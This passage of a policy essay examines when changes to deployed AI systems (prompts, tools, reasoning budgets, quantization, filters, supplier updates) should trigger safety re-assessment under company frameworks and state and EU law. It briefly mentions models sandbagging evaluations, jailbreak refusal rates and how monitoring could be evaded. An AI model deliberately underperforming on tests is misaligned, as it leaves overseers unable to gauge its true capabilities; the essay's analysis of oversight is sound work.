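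The main advantage of scheduled reviews is that they cover a change even if nobody recognizes it as important. Anthropic's next report has to cover all its public models as they are then, including new tools and higher effort settings. It also has to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the last report, even temporary ones. Scheduled reviews are good at eventually finding mistakes in safeguards, but bad at preventing them. For example, Anthropic's inactive bioweapon filters came to light in a risk report, but only after 11 months.

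### OpenAI's rule for changed deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company rule that best fits configuration changes. The framework defines a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Capabilities Report records what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report describes how OpenAI limits the risk.

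OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- an agentic system, including a significant one for internal use, that substantially extends the capability frontier;
- a significant change in a model's deployment conditions that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable";
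- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

An agentic system is a model with tools and scaffolding around it, so OpenAI may have to test a new system even if it uses an old model. OpenAI's examples of changed deployment conditions are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding "significant new features". A code tool probably counts as a significant new feature. A higher effort setting is less clearly a feature, but the general rule still covers it if it gives the model a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

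"Plausible" is a much lower bar than "materially undermined", the test in the EU Code of Practice, because OpenAI has to act on a possibility. But the rule is also narrow, since a change that makes a model considerably better at hacking needs no new assessment if the model could not plausibly reach the next threshold and the existing reports still apply. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether the framework applies.

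According to a footnote, if a model has not reached High capability, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This criticism is weaker for quantization, because lowering a model's precision is not meant to add abilities.

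The exemption now applies to fewer of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity rating as High, and the later Astra model has reached Critical. Running these models at lower precision might weaken a refusal or a monitor that the Safeguards Report relies on. Given Egashira and colleagues' findings on quantized models, OpenAI would need to check for this before assuming that the old report still held.

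### OpenAI's second framework and the changes since August

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

For models under EU law, OpenAI will update the Model Report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. It gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The examples do not include increased inference compute, which the Code of Practice lists.

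OpenAI's rule for the six-month update also differs from the Code's. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed, whereas the Code's exception allows no change at all, including in propensities and affordances. Suppose OpenAI connects a model to customers' email accounts and its test scores stay the same. The model's affordances have changed, so the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's wording would let the company skip the update. This may just be loose drafting, since the published framework is only a summary and signing the Code commits OpenAI to the Code's own terms. Still, an employee who relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that no update is needed.

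OpenAI has since tightened its practice, apparently without publishing a revised Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company promised to develop the framework further. It had also begun to require monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools. This rule applies to a combination of model and configuration, so connecting a tool brings a text-only use of Astra under it. The monitoring takes a lot of computation, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitors.

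In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. The trigger would be a training run, so the requirement would not apply when OpenAI changes the configuration of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards from research to external deployment, including sandboxes, monitoring and measures that block misuse.

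### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind began with numerical triggers too. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The third version, of September 2025, relies on judgement instead. The company assesses a model before its first external release, and assesses later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Adding a tool could easily have either effect, but it would lead to a new assessment only if the company counts the same weights with a new tool as a new version.

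| Framework | What starts a new assessment | Who decides | Inference settings mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Prompting and scaffolding, under the six-month trigger |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last report; sooner for a significantly more capable model | The same two people; also the board and an oversight trust if the case relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with other developers' | None as a trigger |
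| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not yet addressed | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | New features; highest settings and best scaffolds, for testing |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Grounds for accepting the risk materially undermined; a check every six months | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Integrations |
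| Google DeepMind, version 3 | First external release; later versions that are materially better or have meaningful new capabilities | Internal governance bodies | Scaffolding, for testing |

None of these frameworks treats a larger reasoning budget by itself as a trigger. The companies rely mainly on testing the model at demanding settings before release.

### Testing with a safety margin

A developer can avoid re-assessing many later changes by testing the strongest configuration first. If a model stays below a dangerous level of capability at the highest effort, with the best available tools and with its refusals removed, it should also stay below that level at weaker settings. A safety margin between the test result and the dangerous level allows for improvements that nobody has yet thought of.

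Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluators should use the highest-capability system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests on models without safety mechanisms and an allowance for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also included a safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products in the months after the test. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level.

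The margin also has to cover any improvement before the next test. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to forecast whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before then. A developer that tests every six months needs a larger margin than one that tests every month, because its users have more time between tests to find better prompts and build better agents.

Developers can also act before the evidence is conclusive. On August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all the model's agentic uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

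### When the margin fails

A margin fails if users can buy more inference than the developer tested. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks dangerous, and its model scores 38% with 10 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget adds four percentage points, a logarithmic pattern like the one AISI found for its cyber tasks.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Remaining margin |
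|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 38% | 12 points |
| 20 million | 42% | 8 points |
| 40 million | 46% | 4 points |
| 80 million | 50% | None |

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attacker could use up the whole margin for $800 per attempt. A developer that limits each attempt to 40 million tokens keeps four points of margin, unless attackers can bypass the limit by saving their progress and restarting. Without a limit, the developer cannot rely on the 38% at all. Developers should therefore state their margin in tokens or dollars as well as percentage points, and check it against what customers can buy.

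Developers have struggled to say how large a margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its tests and a dangerous model. By Ord's rule, this would cover about 13 times the tested amount of inference. AISI's time-horizon comparison used a twentyfold increase in tokens. By the same rule, that is worth about eight times the training, which would exceed the buffer. The rule is only a rough average over different tasks, but it shows that a buffer designed for training can be too small for inference.

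Anthropic never properly established the buffer in one of the areas it tested. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could not predict confidently with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates. That was an honest reason to remove the sixfold figure in October 2024, but the removal leaves outsiders with less to check.

Weak elicitation can also make a margin look larger than it is. Anthropic admitted that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step, but it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Still, a single-attempt score can greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can try many times and check which attempt worked.

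Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework offers the options of finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using a conservative upper estimate of the model's true ability. Without one of these, a large margin could be the result of sandbagging.

New scaffolding is harder to anticipate, because a developer can test only the tools it has. OpenAI's framework therefore commits the company to tracking changes in elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations when needed. The margin approach thus depends partly on the developer noticing what its customers and competitors have built.

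Once a model crosses a threshold, capability tests with a safety margin no longer help show that it is safe to release. Its developer has to rely on safeguards, and a filter that works at one setting may fail at a looser one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a route to advanced cybersecurity work, and notes that they do not reflect the default production configuration. The results cover what the model can do if OpenAI later gives more people that access. Whether it should do so depends on who those people are and how well OpenAI monitors them.

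How much a filter matters also depends on the model behind it. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Other safeguards have to handle the rest. Removing the filter would therefore expose almost five times as many of these requests with Sol as with Astra, though Astra's answers could be more dangerous because it is better at hacking.

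### What California means by "substantially modified"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the kinds of output it produces and any restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

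California's act does not define the most important term, "substantially modified". Each large developer must decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and describe in its published framework how it makes that decision.

Lawyers could read the phrase in two ways. On a narrow reading, a developer modifies a model only if it changes the weights. The act's definition of a frontier model supports this reading, because it refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" when explaining which training computation to count. A new prompt, tool or filter would then never require a report, however much it changed the product.

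On a wider reading, a version is what the developer offers to customers, including its tools and settings. The contents of the report support this reading, because a developer can change a model's intended uses or the restrictions on them without retraining it, and a report describing the old ones would mislead readers. The act is also meant to inform the public about catastrophic risk, which a code tool can increase more than a minor round of fine-tuning can. The wider reading serves the act's purpose better, but the narrow one fits its wording at least as well, and a developer could defend either.

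OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, does not give a test for "substantially modified". Its closest passages, on updates to Model Reports, apply only to models under EU law. It also says OpenAI may choose to run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. The rule about significant changes in deployment conditions is in the Preparedness Framework. It is therefore unclear whether adding a new tool would lead to a new report in California.

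The choice of document affects how easily California can enforce a rule. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise uses separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California would have a harder case against OpenAI for breaking the Preparedness Framework's rule on new features than if the same rule were in the Frontier Governance Framework.

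The companies would still take a legal risk if they ignored their voluntary policies, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A public promise to test certain changes could violate this rule if the developer never intended to keep it.

When SB 53 requires a new report, the duty is mainly to disclose, and the law does not specify which tests the developer has to run. A large developer summarizes the assessments it has done under its own framework, and it may be able to rely on old results if it still considers them valid. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, these regular summaries can bring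 a change to an official's attention without a specific trigger.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. It therefore raises the same question about prompts, tools and filters. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A developer must therefore tell New York sooner if an incident shows that a new setting is dangerous, but customers will already be using the setting by then.

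Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could compare a developer's log of configuration changes with its published rule and ask why some changes led to a new assessment and others did not. This would be especially useful where the developer itself defined which changes require one. It would work only if the developer kept such a log and the rule was precise enough for an auditor to tell whether it had been broken. An annual audit could also come many months after the change.

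### The 10²⁶ threshold

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The 200-billion-weight model in the EU example was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU presumes that it has systemic risk, but SB 53 does not cover it.

The threshold covers computing operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so its model becomes a frontier model. As under the EU threshold, a larger reasoning budget does not add to the count.

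In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. If Kaplan counted the computation as SB 53 does, most of that year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic could then give one of them a code tool, a larger reasoning budget and a looser filter without having to publish a transparency report, even on the widest reading of "substantially modified".

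Anthropic itself is still subject to the law. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" implies that some Claude models are above it. Anthropic's SB 53 framework must cover those models. The Responsible Scaling Policy matters more for the rest, since its Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models regardless of training compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds either. The voluntary policies therefore cover some powerful models that the state law leaves out.

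Like the EU's compute rules, the threshold is easy to apply, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train better models with less computation. To account for this, the act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

### The sample changes under OpenAI's framework and SB 53

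Suppose a large developer follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model has reached High capability in biology, and its Safeguards Report relies on an output filter. It scored just below High in cybersecurity. The developer tested the model only at the old settings, and its framework under SB 53 does not specify what counts as a substantial modification. The developer now makes each of the sample changes separately.

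| Sample change | New assessment under the Preparedness Framework? | New transparency report under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | Only if the Safeguards Report relies on the old prompt, or the new one could unlock High capability | Probably no |
| Sampling setting or threshold altered | Rarely, unless the threshold belongs to a safety filter | Probably no |
| Lower precision | Ordinarily no for cybersecurity; for biology, only if a safeguard might work less well | Probably no |
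| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | Yes, because the model could plausibly reach High in cybersecurity | Arguable |
| Web or code tool added | Yes for a code tool; arguable for web search | Arguable, with the strongest case for a code tool |
| Output filter loosened | Yes, if the old Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies | Arguable |

Whether the larger reasoning budget needs a new assessment depends on how close the model was to the threshold. If it had scored far below High in cybersecurity, the same tenfold increase might not need one. It also matters that the developer had tested only the old budget, not the highest settings, which OpenAI's framework recommends testing.

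Under the narrow reading of SB 53, only a change to the weights matters, and quantization does change the served weights. But the developer has not trained the model further, and few people would describe a version that takes less compute to run and gives nearly the same answers as substantially modified. Adding a code tool changes no weights but could alter the risk far more. If a developer's framework said "we publish a new report when the weights change", the rule would be clear, but it would require a report for quantization and not for the code tool.

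Loosening the filter could break the law even if it did not require a new report. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a developer that had promised to keep a filter of a certain strength would breach that duty by weakening it. A developer that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to challenge, which gives companies a reason to describe their filters vaguely.

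## Changes made by someone else or in small steps

In the cases so far, the party that obtained an assessment knew about the change because it had made the change itself, but it often does not know when someone else makes one. A company that rents a language model may not be told when the supplier changes how it serves the model, and a vendor may not learn that a customer has moved a cut-off. An operator can also drift far from the assessed configuration through a series of small changes, even if it tests each one carefully and every test passes.

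### What a pinned version freezes

Companies that rent out models often offer the same model under two names. A general name, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should keep pointing to the same version. Engineers call using the dated name *version pinning*.

The best-known argument for pinning comes from a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, it found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The study compared two openly different versions, so it is not evidence of a secret change by OpenAI. But a customer who used the model's general name would have moved from one version to the other without changing any code. Those models are long obsolete, but customers who use general names still have the same problem.

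Pinning a model version normally fixes only the trained weights, so the supplier can still change the chips, the serving software, the filters or the numerical precision. The serving faults that degraded Claude in 2025 occurred without a new model version. Even the weights stay fixed only as long as the supplier keeps serving the named model. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. It announced this in a public changelog, but customers who relied on the name without reading the changelog did not know.

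Pins also expire when suppliers retire old models. An operator that needs a real freeze has to download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where it controls every layer and can compute a digest of the weights. It cannot do this with the strongest closed models.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer who cannot inspect the supplier's servers can still test for changes by comparing answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the basic method. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted reference, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the customer's own copy of an open model or the same service at an earlier date.

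*DiFR* (2025) describes a variant by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the reference model's probabilities. The ranks spread evenly if the two models are the same, so bunched ranks indicate a difference.

Tests like these cost too much to run every hour. A project called DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

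*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes. Some services return the probabilities of the top candidate tokens along with the answer. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token back, and records the logarithms of those probabilities. The values vary from request to request, so the test averages them over several requests from each of two periods and measures the gap between the averages. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces a gap as large as the real one, the test reports that the service has changed.

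To see how small a change their test can catch, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, using a little fine-tuning, random noise or deleted weights. The table compares their test with two others. The detection score is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | What it sends | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
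|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the clear advantage is the price, which Chauvin and colleagues calculated at GPT-4.1's rates.

They then checked 189 real services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. That is 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, so a company that builds on one of these services should expect about one a year. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 a year, while the 19 OpenAI services, including the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had none. Nobody outside the providers can say how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked about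 earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the services that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other because of rounding and server load. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them.

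Each check sends five such prompts, three times each. A prompt that is still tied gives three identical draws a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would raise too many false alarms. If all five are still tied, they would all give identical draws in only about one check in a thousand. On the same pricing, the method reached a detection score of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Over 23 days it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services, including the Together AI redirect. The team found tied prompts on only 78% of the 131 services it searched, so the method does not work everywhere.

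Both methods can detect changes that may not matter for re-assessment, such as a single step of fine-tuning, and could miss changes that do. A filter that acts only on dangerous requests would probably not affect the reply to "x", so a supplier could loosen it unnoticed. A higher cap on reasoning might not change the first token either. A supplier could also recognize the monitoring prompts and answer them from a stored copy, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if caught would deter most. An alarm is best treated as a reason to run the full re-assessment tests, and the absence of one is weak evidence that the safeguards are intact.

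### Customers and connected systems

The vendor of a high-risk system has the opposite problem from the company that rents a model, because its customers change the settings while its own product stays the same. An employer that lowers the cut-off on a CV ranker may have become the provider of a new system, while the original vendor still treats that employer's complaints and error reports as if they concerned the version it assessed.

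Sometimes nobody edits the affected system at all. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from four vendors:

- System A scores each patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and sounds an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter alarm limits for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to spare nurses false alarms.
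- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated B and C with A's old scores.

This can hurt patients. Suppose, hypothetically, that A used to overstate the risk for older people, and the update moves 1,000 of them from high risk to low. Of these, 80 will get worse after surgery. C catches 90% of such cases with its tight limits and 70% with its loose ones, so it would have caught 72 of the 80 before the update and now catches 56. Sixteen more patients deteriorate without an alarm, and D may classify some of them as ready to go home, but nurses get fewer false alarms from the other 920.

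A's vendor can truthfully report an improvement, and C's vendor that it changed nothing. The same thing would happen if A's vendor had changed only the configuration, by moving the threshold between high and low risk and leaving the model alone. The legal test applies to a change *to* a system, and C has not changed. CERRE leaves open how the test should work when the risk comes from the connection between systems, and who should be responsible for that risk.

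Only the hospital can see all four. It could run A's old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, feed both sets of scores into a test copy of C, and count the alarms that differ. This is ordinary engineering, but the hospital has to know the update is coming.

### Who has to tell whom

The AI Act contains little on changes made by suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. It does not list what the agreement must contain, so whether the provider gets advance notice of a new filter or a cheaper chip depends on the agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

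| What happens | Who knows first | Who relies on the old assessment | Duty to tell them under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model supplier changes its service | The supplier | The provider of the high-risk system | Whatever their written agreement says |
| The supplier's own supplier makes a change | A company the provider may never have heard of | The same provider | Article 25(4) is largely silent |
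| A customer modifies the system | The customer | The original vendor | No direct duty |
| One system's update disturbs another | The vendor that made the update | The other vendors and the hospital | No specific duty between vendors |

On the third row, CERRE notes that a customer who becomes a provider must register the system in an EU database, but does not appear to have a direct duty to notify the original vendor. Two other duties partly fill this gap. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems in use and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Either duty could reveal the hospital's problem, but probably only after some alarms had failed to sound.

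The problem in the second row is the hardest to fix. In CERRE's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), Schnurr points out that a provider cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify. Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain, with each supplier collecting what it needs from its own suppliers. This is sensible and follows existing contracts.

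Schnurr also wants the duty to apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. This would protect a search engine operator that doesn't know an AI agent is querying its service. It would also let a large model supplier avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms of service, although Schnurr would not let a supplier rely on that sentence if it knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. Rules this narrow would suit large suppliers, and Microsoft is among the companies that gave the series support or input.

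### How small changes add up

An operator can also lose track of its own system through small changes. Suppose a system failed on 2% of cases when it was assessed, and its operator accepts any change that raises the previous version's failure rate by no more than one percentage point. After ten changes that each use the full allowance, the system fails on 12% of cases.

| Changes so far | Failure rate | Compared with the last version | Compared with the assessed configuration |
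|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 3% | +1 point | +1 point |
| 2 | 4% | +1 point | +2 points |
| 5 | 7% | +1 point | +5 points |
| 10 | 12% | +1 point | +10 points |

Every change passes, but the system ends up failing six times as often as the version the assessor approved. If the operator had compared each version with the assessed configuration, it would have stopped at the second change.

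Some losses and gains would cancel out, but operators who cut costs tend to make changes in the same direction, such as lower precision, shorter reasoning and cheaper hardware. Testing more prompts does not help either, because the problem is the choice of baseline. With the non-inferiority test described earlier, at 2,400 prompts per version, a true loss of half a point passes about one time in three. With four times as many prompts, it passes about three times in four, because the larger test correctly finds that the loss is within the margin.

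Drug regulators call this *bio-creep*, in which each new drug is nearly as good as the last and the standard slowly falls. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of five points. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other. The next update did the reverse, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures decline.

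Comparing updates only with the first version also has a weakness, because later improvements can be lost. In another simulation, the proposed updates got better for a while and then alternated between worse and better. A policy that compared updates only with the original approved nearly all of them, since even the bad ones outperformed the original, and patients kept losing improvements they had already had. Feng and colleagues got better results by requiring each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. For the legal question, a change should be compared with the assessed configuration, because the permission is based on it. An operator that cares about its users would also compare the change with the best version since then.

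The comparison has to use current cases. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual ways of controlling these errors work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. If the patients or applicants have changed, a score from two years ago is a poor baseline, and the operator should run the assessed configuration again on current cases. The operator therefore has to keep that configuration working, which it cannot do once a supplier has retired the model.

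As a backstop to the EU's substantial modification rule, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial one. It says regulators should weigh this against the extra compliance burden, which it does not estimate. By a rough calculation, the burden is small for a system that decides who gets a job or a hospital bed. A quarterly comparison with 2,400 prompts on each of two versions produces 19,200 answers a year. At 5,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the computation costs $960 a year. If a person needs two minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 640 hours a year. Where the two versions seldom disagree, running the same 620 prompts on both cuts that to about 165 hours.

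### Update opacity

Even if all the companies involved keep each other informed, the doctor or recruiter who uses the system may be unable to say why the same input now gives a different output. Ferrario and Hatherley call this *update opacity*. It can arise because nobody recorded what changed, because the record is in a file the user never sees, or because the user sees the record but cannot make practical sense of it.

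Their main example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months of use, the vendor retrains the model and adjusts its decision threshold because the hospitals' scanners have new firmware. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases flip more often. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this makes a wrong decision. The vendor can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor about the change.

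One proposal is a numerical rule for when to tell users about an update. The vendor keeps a list of measurements, compares each update with the system as first deployed, and discloses the update if the total difference exceeds a threshold. A simple version adds up the absolute differences. Suppose overall accuracy goes from 0.91 to 0.92, the false alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.09, and the share of over-75s recommended for transfer from 0.30 to 0.38. The total is 0.10, so with a threshold of 0.05 the doctors get a notice. If the vendor had never measured transfers among the over-75s, the total would be 0.02 and the doctors would get no notice, because the rule only counts changes in measurements on the list.

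The rule catches slow drift because it compares each version with the first deployment. A rule for notifying users also needs to compare each new version with the one they are used to. Suppose the vendor finds a fault after a year and restores the original version. The system now matches the first deployment, so the rule requires no notice, but doctors who have spent months getting used to the newer behaviour face an abrupt change.

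### Which remedies are practical

Change notices take little effort to provide. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a good one for the stroke example, a line on the doctor's own screen that gives the date of the update and warns that transfer advice for patients over 75 may differ, with details one tap away and a full record for auditors. But the sender has to know what changed in practice, so a vendor can't send a notice about a change its model supplier made silently.

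A customer's first protection against unannounced changes by a supplier is the contract. A useful clause would require the supplier to give notice, say 30 days ahead, of any change to the served weights, precision, hidden instructions, filters or routing, and to keep the old version available until the customer had tested the new one. For urgent security fixes, the supplier could give notice afterwards. Unlike a hospital chain, a ten-person software firm cannot negotiate such a clause, which is the best argument for the voluntary model terms that the AI Office may write under Article 25(4).

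Every operator that rents a model for a consequential use should pin the version, which usually takes one line of code, and plan for the date when the pin expires. Outside monitoring costs so little that there is hardly a reason to skip it, and it gives operators some way to check whether the supplier is keeping its commitments. The monitoring should include a few dozen prompts from the operator's own work and some that the filters should block, because changes in how the system handles these are the least likely to show up in a test that sends only the letter "x".

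## Which rule should trigger re-assessment

A re-assessment rule has to identify the few changes that matter before anyone has the results of a full test. Existing regimes use five kinds of trigger, often in combination.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change, such as a new tool | Changes with well-known risks | Harmful changes that look minor | Low, since an engineer consults a list | Anyone who can read the change log |
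| Measured effect | Harm that the tests cover | Harm that they don't cover | High, since every change needs some testing | Someone with both versions and the test set |
| Departure from a pre-approved range | Settings that nobody has tested | Bad combinations inside the range | High at first, then low | Anyone who can read the running settings |
| Passage of time | Unnoticed changes and slow drift | Harm between two reviews | The same every year, even if nothing changes | Anyone who knows the date of the last review |
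| Incident | Harm that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Low until something goes wrong | Users, journalists and authorities, if they hear of it |

A list of **kinds of change** is the easiest rule for engineers to use, but Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code would have passed as a style edit on almost any list. Lists can also require unnecessary tests. A larger reasoning budget matters a great deal for hacking but hardly at all for answering health questions. Ord gives two signs that a task benefits from more inference: people solve it by thinking methodically, and it takes them a long time. A list could use these signs to require a test for an agent that works on software projects but not for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

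The **measured effect** of a change is closest to what a regulator cares about, but using it as a trigger is partly circular because the operator has to test a change to find out whether to test it. In practice, the operator would run a small test, then a larger one if the result looked bad. The outcome would then depend heavily on who picks the tests. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, warn of "benchmark shopping", in which a developer avoids stricter duties by choosing benchmarks that make its model look less capable. They also cite a demonstration that software can search systematically for a fairness metric that justifies a given decision. Requiring the operator to use the original assessment's tests would make this much harder.

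With a **pre-approved range**, as in the FDA's change control plans, a change triggers re-assessment if it moves a setting outside the range. The weakness of this rule is that the range can include untested combinations of settings. Suppose an operator wants to be free to change five settings and tests three values of each. Changing one setting at a time takes 11 configurations (the default, plus two alternatives for each setting), but there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. An operator who tested only those 11 and later changes two settings at once is still inside the range but has no direct evidence about how the system behaves with that combination.

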